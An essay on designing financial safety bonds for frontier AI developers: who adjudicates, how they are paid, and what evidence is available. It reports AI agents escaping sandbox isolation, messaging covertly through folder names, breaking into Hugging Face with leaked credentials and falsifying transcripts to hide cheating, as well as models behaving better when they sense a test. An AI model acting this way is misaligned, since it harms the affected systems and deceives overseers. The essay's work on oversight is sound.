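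The EU did impose fines for a different offense, misreporting public finances. In 2015 it fined Spain about €19 million because officials had misreported figures for the Valencia region, and it later fined Austria over figures from Salzburg. These fines were small, and it was hard to call false figures a matter of economic judgment. In 2024 the EU reduced the fines for excessive deficits to at most 0.05% of GDP for each six months, partly to make the threat of a fine more credible.

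A safety bond has one advantage over the pact, which is that the developer hands over the money before any breach. Under the pact, the finance ministers had to vote to take a deposit from a colleague's country, and if they did nothing, the country kept its money. But a panel of rival developers would have the same incentives as the ministers.

### Inspectors who knew where to look

Discretion worked much better in a study of pollution inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment with the state's environmental regulator at about 960 industrial plants. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing the plants itself.

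The extra inspections made plants in the group only slightly more likely to comply with pollution limits. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on the visits the regulator chose, which suggests that officials already knew roughly where to look.

Duflo and colleagues then used a mathematical model to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of less discretion. They estimated that the regulator visited half the plants less than once a year, but might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. The inspections it chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, even though it had rather poor information about how much each plant polluted. Better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

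The result is good evidence against forcing a regulator to divide its attention equally. It applies less directly to AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could inspect them all. The benefit of discretion would have to come from choosing which models, logs and employees to examine. The threefold figure also assumes that the regulator is trying to reduce pollution as much as it can, which probably isn't true of some regulators.

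### Discretion to search and discretion to forgive

The inspectors in Gujarat had to find breaches that the polluters wanted to hide, and their discretion let them use hunches that no rule could have captured. Everyone already knew that Germany's deficit was above 3%, so the finance ministers' discretion mostly affected whether Germany would face any consequences. An AI regulator will often start out like the inspectors, because the evidence is inside the company. Once it has found that a covered model ran for 40 days without a listed safeguard, its discretion will mostly affect whether the company faces any consequences, as the ministers' did for Germany.

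A bond should therefore give a regulator wide freedom to decide where to look for breaches but very little freedom to excuse them. Some breaches deserve to be excused, such as a retest missed because of a power cut, and drafters can't anticipate every such case. But the regulator should have to publish its reasons for excusing a breach, and somebody else should be able to challenge them. Discretion over punishment is most dangerous when a case ends if the regulator simply doesn't respond, when officials depend on the developer for something like military software, or when the people judging the case expect to be defendants later.

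American environmental law has a useful remedy for when a regulator doesn't act. Under the Clean Water Act, people affected by pollution can usually sue the polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case diligently. A bond could similarly let the named independent organizations take a claim to the private board if the regulator hadn't acted within 60 days. If the regulator pursued only 30% of provable breaches and these organizations pursued half of the rest, 65% would be pursued in total, more than the 58% needed to deter the $500 million breach.

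The parties can't appoint an attorney general as their adjudicator, because a private contract can't oblige a public official to rule on it. They could instead agree that an official finding triggers forfeiture, for example a court's judgment that the developer failed to comply with its framework under SB 53. The obligee would then benefit from the state's subpoenas at almost no cost.

But companies often settle such cases without admitting anything, which leaves no judgment. With $2 billion at stake, a developer would gladly pay the state a few million dollars more for a settlement that avoided the word "violation". The bond should therefore treat any payment to settle a claim about the framework as grounds for a hearing before the private board, which would decide for itself whether the developer broke the promise. A settlement shouldn't automatically cause forfeiture, since an innocent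 developer may pay $1 million to avoid a long lawsuit. The contract should also require the developer to give the board every document it gave the state.

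## Who pays the adjudicator, and does it matter?

Taxpayers fund a regulator, but somebody else has to pay a private board. The developer is the obvious candidate, since it has the money and wants the benefits of posting a bond. But if the developer also chooses the board and decides whether to rehire it, the board risks losing future income each time it rules against the developer.

Suppose an auditing firm decides whether the developer has broken the redrafted cyber promise, and expects to make $10 million in profit from this work over the next five years. The firm will keep the work if it clears the developer, but has only a 40% chance of keeping it if it finds a breach, so finding a breach costs it $6 million on average. If the firm clears a developer it knows to be guilty, there is a 10% chance that it will be exposed, which would damage its reputation and cost it $30 million of business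 with other clients. The expected loss from clearing a guilty developer is therefore $3 million, half the expected loss from reporting the breach.

Few auditors would reason this coldly, but they might favor a client in doubtful cases without noticing. If that bias led the firm to let off more than about a fifth of the developers it would otherwise have penalized, guilty and innocent alike, the $2 billion bond would no longer deter the $500 million breach.

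An adjudicator can also favour a developer without receiving any fees. It may have friends there, hope for a job there, or need the company's permission to see its models. Rules about fees don't address these influences. Job prospects seem to matter in credit rating, where analysts sometimes leave to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before they moved, the analysts had rated their future employers too generously, but not the other companies they covered.

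### When Standard & Poor's changed its customers

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the issuer is to repay. Moody's began charging issuers for its ratings in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors for its corporate ratings until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this difference in timing to compare S&P's ratings against Moody's for nearly 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

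S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did while investors paid it. Once issuers paid instead, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality. The recession of the mid-1970s can't easily explain the change, since both agencies were rating the same bonds.

The study doesn't establish which ratings were more accurate. S&P may have been too harsh when its customers were investors, who presumably wanted to hear about every danger. An adjudicator paid by the obligee might similarly find breaches that never happened, so having the obligee pay instead of the developer could just replace missed forfeitures with unjustified ones. The public wouldn't pay either, because everyone would benefit from an accurate ruling on a safety bond whether or not they had paid for it.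 Economists often attribute S&P's switch away from charging investors to a similar problem, since photocopiers let investors share ratings for free.

Better evidence of inaccuracy comes from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and divide them into slices. The lower slices absorb losses first, so the top slice usually gets the highest rating, AAA. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the size of the AAA slice that a leading agency's model supported with the size the agency approved, across 916 CDOs.

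The agency often approved a larger AAA slice than its model supported. The CDOs for which the model supported only a small AAA slice got the largest upward adjustments, and larger adjustments were followed by worse downgrades. Before April 2007, 91% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down. With the adjustments and the looser standard both counted, the average AAA slice had the protection expected of BBB, the lowest investment grade.

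This doesn't prove that fees were the motive, but Griffin and Tang could find little else that explained the adjustments. The agency had a precise model and overrode it. The tester in the redrafted cyber promise has similar freedom in setting up and replacing the Cyber Test. A developer that pays the tester could benefit from that freedom even if the trigger's wording stayed the same.

### The case for reputation

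Rating agencies have long argued that nobody would pay for their ratings if investors stopped believing them. Covitz and Harrison (2003) found some support for this in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation*. If agencies delayed bad news to protect valuable clients, bond prices should already have fallen by the time those clients were downgraded. In about 2,000 rating changes, they found no sign that these conflicts of interest had much influence, and concluded that the agencies cared mainly about their reputations.

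Both findings could be right, because the corporate bond market has many issuers, none of which matters much to an agency, while the CDO market depended on a few banks that repeatedly brought deals. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) modeled the difference in *Rating the Raters*. In their model, concern for reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When those products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it exploits its reputation most when that reputation is strongest.

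Frontier AI looks more like the CDO market because there are only a few developers, and losing one as a client would hurt an auditor badly. An auditor's mistakes may also stay hidden for longer. Investors eventually found out that many AAA slices were bad when they lost money, but a breach that an auditor overlooks may never cause visible harm.

### Gujarat's auditors

The most direct evidence that changing an auditor's incentives can work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system.

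They randomly put 233 plants into the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system changed several things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee, higher than the going rate, from a central pool.
- Independent engineers measured the pollution again at a random sample of the places the auditors had visited.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

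Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors were making them up. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. Plants in the new system then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

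Plants were chosen for the new system at random, so these improvements can be credited to the package as a whole. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the entry of better firms can't be the whole explanation. But every plant with a randomly assigned auditor also had the pooled fee and the re-checks, so we can't tell how well any of these measures would have worked alone. The higher fee may have helped by covering the cost of taking real samples. The accuracy bonus began for all the new system's auditors at once, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed in the second year.

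The old auditors had reported roughly one in eight of the true violations. If an adjudicator found only that share of the breaches it should have found, the largest breach that the $2 billion bond deters would fall from $626 million to about $74 million, even if false findings fell in the same proportion. AI evaluators are probably much more honest than those auditors, since many are researchers who took the work because they worry about AI. But the Gujarat trial suggests that a measurable trigger isn't enough to prevent bias, because the auditors there underreported violations of a limit on airborne particles, which is about as measurable as a trigger can be.

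### An auditor by December 31

Six AI companies have promised to hire auditors on terms that leave this problem open. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with the White House that calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

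*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges are voluntary, so a company that misses a date forfeits nothing.

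If "hire" means that each company picks and pays its own auditor, this is the old Gujarat system without a regulator to receive the reports. The board committee could help if it controls the appointment, because its members have less reason than the managers to want a flattering audit. But they still owe their duties to the company, which would lose a bond.

### Assessors who take no fee

Some of the best-known AI evaluators avoid depending on fees by refusing payment. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, now has six people working inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and details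 of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

*Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* explains that METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude should not be called audits, and that the testers worked under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what they had found.

Redactions can still remove most of what a reader needs to check a finding. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the post, a broader power than the October announcement describes. Anthropic used this right to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to reveal that they rested on redacted evidence.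 This may be a reasonable compromise for research, but few people would accept a board's decision to take $2 billion from a developer, or to let it keep the money, if the developer had redacted the main evidence.

An earlier arrangement gave Anthropic even more influence. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR was not paid for this work, so the absence of a fee does not by itself show that an evaluator is independent.

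METR does accept help in kind. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have provided access and tokens, the units by which developers charge for the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for the November assessment, METR used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyze data.

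The harshest criticism of the arrangement comes from Gyges (2026), who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Free tokens are worth money, METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through other organizations, to donors who have invested in Anthropic, and notes that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

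The donor argument is the weakest of these, because it depends on what people intended when they passed money from one organization to another, and Gyges admits having no proof. The access argument is much stronger. METR can't study Anthropic's unreleased models without Anthropic's consent, so access could influence METR's judgment the way fees influenced rating agencies.

METR's record offers some evidence that this hasn't happened. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly rejected part of Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It found that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. But METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the basis of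 other evidence, and a ruling that forfeited $2 billion would test the relationship more than a bad review, because it would do the company far more harm.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI invited four organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its work in November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a pilot that appears much more restrictive.

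Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they get any further access they request. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also gets the unredacted report.

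The pilot lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while OpenAI decides how much access to give it for the second. This puts Transluce under the same pressure as a contract up for renewal would, although no fee is involved.

Apollo Research has a longer pilot, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI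 refuses to confirm it, Apollo can still report the refusal.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has a different relationship with OpenAI. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but an adjudicator whose owners could receive such an offer from the company it rules against has a far bigger conflict of interest than any fee would create.

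None of the four has agreed to decide whether OpenAI should forfeit anything, and their terms may suit a research pilot. The same terms would be poor for an adjudicator, because a developer with a bond at stake shouldn't approve the people who judge it, control what they see or decide whether they are reappointed.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

The table applies several remedies to the auditing firm in the first example. The firm has a financial reason to be honest when the last column is larger than the middle one.

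| Change | Cost to the firm of finding a breach | Expected cost to the firm of hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | $3 million |
| Fees from a common pool, but the developer still picks the firm | $6 million | $3 million |
| Random assignment, or one fixed term without renewal | Nothing | $3 million |
| Re-checks that raise the chance of exposure from 10% to 20% | $6 million | $6 million |
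| A $30 million bond posted by the firm | $6 million | $6 million |
| Re-checks and the firm's bond together | $6 million | $12 million |

Pooling the fees doesn't help here, because the developer can still take the work elsewhere. The developer must be unable to stop the payments, and a cash bond offers a simple way to ensure that. At 5% interest, $2 billion in escrow earns $100 million a year, and the escrow agent could set aside $10 million of that for the adjudicator before paying the developer anything. The developer would still bear the cost but couldn't threaten to withhold the money. If a bank's letter of credit backs the bond instead, the developer should pay the fees for the whole term in advance. An industry pool with a yearly budget would be riskier, since six developers could agree to underfund it.

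Random assignment removes an evaluator's incentive to please a developer in order to be rehired, but it needs a reasonably large group of qualified firms. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors, while frontier AI has few developers and few evaluators. METR has only about 35 employees, according to Gyges. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission for its other research shouldn't judge that developer's bond, which would rule out METR for both Anthropic and OpenAI. For now, there might be only two or three evaluators to choose from.

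A single fixed term is easier to arrange. The outside body that appoints the three-member board could give each member one term of, say, four years. Only that body could remove a member, and only for misconduct or incapacity. Members should also agree not to work for any bonded developer for two years after they leave the board. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. A retired judge may find these limits easier to accept than a young researcher whose most likely next employer is a developer.

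Re-checking a random sample works better for testers than for judges. A second laboratory could repeat a random fifth of the quarterly Cyber Tests and compare the scores. But a bond may lead to only a handful of disputes over its life, which is too few to sample. The main check on the board's decisions would have to be its published reasons, with arbitration available to the losing side.

Making the auditor post its own bond is appealing because it applies the same logic one level up, but someone then has to decide whether the auditor broke its promise. That is manageable if a second laboratory gets a very different score on the same test, and much harder if two panels disagree about what "adequate" means. The penalty also has to cover both kinds of error, because an auditor that forfeits $30 million for clearing a guilty developer and nothing for condemning an innocent one has a reason to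 find breaches where there are none.

An auditor's bond also can't be large enough to protect against a determined briber. Once a breach has reached the adjudicator, a favorable ruling is worth about $1.26 billion to the developer, which is the $2 billion forfeiture multiplied by the 63% chance that neither a waiver nor a court would prevent it. If the developer hints at $50 million of future consulting work and the chance of exposure is 10%, the auditor would need a bond of about $470 million to make refusing the better choice, and hardly any evaluator could post that much. The safety bond's terms should therefore ban the developer from giving its adjudicators other work, gifts or job offers, and should treat a secret violation of the ban as a hidden breach, for which the developer forfeits the full $2 billion.

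## Who must prove breach, and with what evidence?

An adjudicator with no ties to the developer may still lack the evidence to decide. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. If a bond had been at stake, the side with the burden of proof would probably have lost, whether critics had to prove that the model had this ability or OpenAI had to prove that it didn't.

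### When the evidence runs out

The party with the burden of proof must convince the adjudicator, and loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. The burden normally falls on the party making the claim, which for a safety bond is the obligee.

The standard of proof is how sure the adjudicator must be. In most civil cases, a claim must be more likely true than not. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for some serious civil claims and proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases. The formula from Feess and colleagues implied that an adjudicator should be 75% to 80% sure before ordering any forfeiture in the $2 billion schedule. That is probably close to "clear and convincing", though judges disagree about what percentage the phrase means. The contract should state a standard, because otherwise the adjudicator may demand more proof for larger sums without saying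 so.

Under a presumption, the adjudicator treats one fact as proof of another, usually until someone proves otherwise. The redrafted cyber promise contains an unusually strict presumption that a model without a valid test score is covered. The developer can't rebut it by arguing that the model would have scored badly.

An adverse inference is the assumption that evidence a party withheld would have hurt its case. The classic English example is *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), in which a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them in court, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. American federal courts are now more cautious about lost electronic records, and may presume the records were unfavorable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them.

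A developer's refusal to hand over its logs is stronger evidence of a breach when honest developers would rarely refuse. Suppose an adjudicator puts the chance of a breach at 30% before asking for the logs, and 60% of guilty developers would withhold them. If only 5% of honest developers would also withhold them, a refusal raises that chance to about 84%. If half of honest developers would, perhaps because they guard all their trade secrets, it rises to only about 34%. A developer that has agreed in advance to hand over particular logs has few innocent reasons to withhold them, so its refusal is much stronger evidence.

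### Three rules for the same bond

The redrafted promise assumed an 80% chance that evidence reaches the adjudicator and a 90% chance that the adjudicator then finds a breach. Of 100 breaches that the wording covers, the obligee can therefore prove 72. Comparing different rules takes some further assumptions about the other 28, all of them invented:

- In 10, the obligee never suspects a breach.
- In 10, the obligee suspects one, but the developer withholds the records.
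- In 5, the adjudicator sees all the records and remains in doubt.
- In 3, the records wrongly suggest that the developer complied.

Assume as before that the obligee makes a false call in 15 of every 100 cases involving honest developers. In 5 of those 15, the evidence wrongly shows a breach, and in 6 it clears the developer. In 3, the developer hands over everything but the evidence still doesn't settle the matter, and in 1 the developer has lost the records.

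| Rule | Breaches found per 100 that the wording covers | Missed forfeitures | False forfeitures | Largest breach deterred | Honest developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligee must prove breach | 72 | 64% | 5% | $626 million | $100 million |
| Developer must prove compliance | 87 | 56% | 9% | $697 million | $180 million |
| Obligee must prove breach, but silence counts as breach | 82 | 59% | 6% | $707 million | $120 million |

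Missed forfeitures remain common under every rule because gaps in the wording, waivers and the courts still save about half of guilty developers.

Making the developer prove compliance catches the most breaches, but it nearly doubles an honest developer's expected loss. It also encourages false calls, since the obligee no longer needs any evidence to win. If false calls rose from 15 cases in 100 to more than about 21, this rule would deter breaches less than the ordinary rule.

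Counting silence as breach seems the best of the three rules. It deters slightly more than the second rule, but the difference is too small to mean much when the numbers are invented. The saving for honest developers is larger, because they can usually produce their records. A guilty developer might respond by faking records instead of withholding them. If faking worked in half of the 10 cases where the developer would have withheld records, the largest breach deterred would fall to about $656 million.

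None of these rules helps with the 10 breaches that the obligee never suspects.

### What OpenAI knew about Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows how long a serious problem can remain unknown outside a company. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. It ran many copies as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

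The agents got around both restrictions by misusing Artifactory, a service that supplied their software packages. They exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet and wrote messages to one another in its folder names. Some of the exercises were impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat on them. They found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. Between July 11 and July 13, they used these credentials, along with flaws they discovered themselves, to break into Hugging Face's systems and download four private code repositories.

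The timeline comes from OpenAI's August 26 technical report and the accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Staff responding to an alert traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the test needn't stop |
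| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| July 19 | A security alert led staff to the agents' activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected the activity to the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public |

Hugging Face had already disclosed a break-in on July 16, without knowing that OpenAI's models were behind it. OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the July 5 problem didn't know about the message board, although other staff had identified it eight days earlier. It also acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The report is unusually candid, and outsiders would know far less without it.

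Suppose a bond had required OpenAI to report any unauthorized internet access by its agents within seven days of becoming aware of it. If the internal team's knowledge counted as awareness, the deadline would have passed in early June, more than a month before the break-in. OpenAI might have met the deadline if only senior leaders' knowledge counted. A bond should therefore count the reporting period from when any employee or monitoring system first records the problem. This would be harsh on a developer whose staff misread an ambiguous alert, so the penalty for a short delay should be no larger than the penalty for a late report.

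### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR planned a two-day visit to OpenAI but spent six days there. OpenAI asked them back twice, first to clear up questions about how it had put the data together, and then to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

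They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that 700 of them had joined the attack. Outside investigators usually get much less access than this. But there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

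OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which covered June 26 to July 13 and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's own investigation. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and wasn't asked to confirm it. The investigators could therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but only OpenAI has given an account of who at the company knew what and when, which an adjudicator would need to investigate.

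OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotations in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

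METR also disclosed that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. A bond would remove much of this pressure by making access a duty, so a developer couldn't refuse future investigations after an unwelcome report.

The most troubling finding for an adjudicator is that agents falsified some of the transcripts. To hide their cheating from the software that scored the exercises, some agents made a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. A developer that hands over every log in good faith could therefore still give the adjudicator false evidence.

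A developer can also miss relevant records in an honest search. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. METR's request seems to have led Anthropic to the missed incident before anyone at METR had read the files.

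### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is true, the public knew about only a small fraction of these incidents.

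Bonta's office had used subpoenas to investigate. It alleges that OpenAI replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

OpenAI disputes this picture. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that company spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that every major AI lab has found the same problem and that the state seemed to be targeting only one. Pusateri added that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. OpenAI could also have had legitimate reasons to redact some material, such as details of unfixed security flaws. In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and there appeared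 to be no public ruling on any of the allegations.

The two sides' accounts differ even on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it found out only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report instead describes an internal alert on July 19, after which OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. The two companies' emails would probably settle this quickly, but outsiders don't have them.

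Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that he also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court might count violations quite differently, but a developer that could lose a $2 billion bond would have far more reason to resist a subpoena.

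If the allegations about the subpoenas are right, even a state with strong legal powers can struggle to get evidence quickly. Bonta can ask a judge to compel OpenAI to produce more evidence, and will probably learn a good deal if the case goes ahead, but this could take months or years. A bond's terms can instead make refusing to produce evidence a reason for forfeiture.

### Tests that a model may recognize

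An adjudicator who can't rely entirely on company records might turn to tests of the model. Such tests are also becoming weaker evidence, because recent models often suspect they are being tested.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. In one such test, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). An adjudicator therefore has reason to ask whether the model behaved differently because it suspected a test. The figure alone doesn't show that the results were wrong, since a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would otherwise.

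There is some evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, tools for reading the model's internal activity linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. OpenAI has acknowledged that test awareness has already influenced some alignment evaluation results.

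A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 gives a sense of how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that the model took a tempting shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% to 53%). peralice calls the work "very tentative", and the experiment used the wording change that had looked most telling in earlier tests, so the average effect may be smaller.

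Suppose a bond were forfeited if a model cheated in more than 20% of test runs. Fable 5.2 would have exceeded that threshold without that sentence and stayed well below it with the sentence. A developer could therefore avoid forfeiture by making the test look more like a test, without faking any results.

Passing a test is then weaker evidence of safety. Suppose half of the models tested are unsafe, and the test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of safe ones. A model that passes has about a 10% chance of being unsafe. If test awareness cuts the share of unsafe models caught to 30%, that chance rises to about 42%. A failed test remains strong evidence that a model is unsafe, since a model that detects a test is unlikely to behave worse than usual.

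The redrafted cyber promise is less exposed to this problem because its trigger measures ability. A model would have to hold back deliberately to lower its score, and the tester's five setups, including further training, are meant to bring out its full ability. Triggers about conduct, such as whether a model obeys security limits, are more exposed. Testers should build conduct tests from real internal tasks, run them with and without obvious signs of a test, and use the worse result. If the results differ widely, the developer shouldn't be able to cite the better one as proof of compliance.

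Records of real use avoid some of these problems, but they may become harder to interpret. METR's investigation relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such oversight possible are weakening. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. A bond that runs for several years shouldn't depend on a model's written reasoning always explaining what it did. A trigger such as "ran a covered model without a listed safeguard" is more reliable than one about a model's intentions, because access and configuration records can prove it.

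### Terms that make the evidence available

After the Hugging Face attack, METR urged developers to log incidents systematically and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, as The Decoder reported. A bond could make this a duty. For the redrafted cyber promise, the terms might read:

1. The developer records what its models do in internal use and testing, on a system that the models can't alter. It keeps these records until at least 90 days after the promise ends, and longer if a dispute is open.
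2. An inspector whom the board appoints may examine the records and interview staff. The inspector chooses which dates, models and records to examine, and may return to ask for more.
3. The developer may mark trade secrets, which the inspector and the board will read under seal. The board decides what to publish.
4. Any employee or contractor may report a suspected breach to the board in confidence, whatever their contract with the developer provides. Retaliation is itself a breach.
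5. A developer that misses a deadline for handing over records forfeits $10 million a day, up to $300 million. If it deliberately destroys, falsifies or withholds them, it forfeits the full $2 billion.

The first term should also require the developer to send the escrow agent a daily digital fingerprint of the records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. This would reveal later tampering without disclosing any secrets. It wouldn't have exposed the transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified, because those were false when first recorded, so the recording system must also be out of the models' reach. The retention period needs to be long because breaches can take months to come to light. Anthropic's fourth incident took about seven months.

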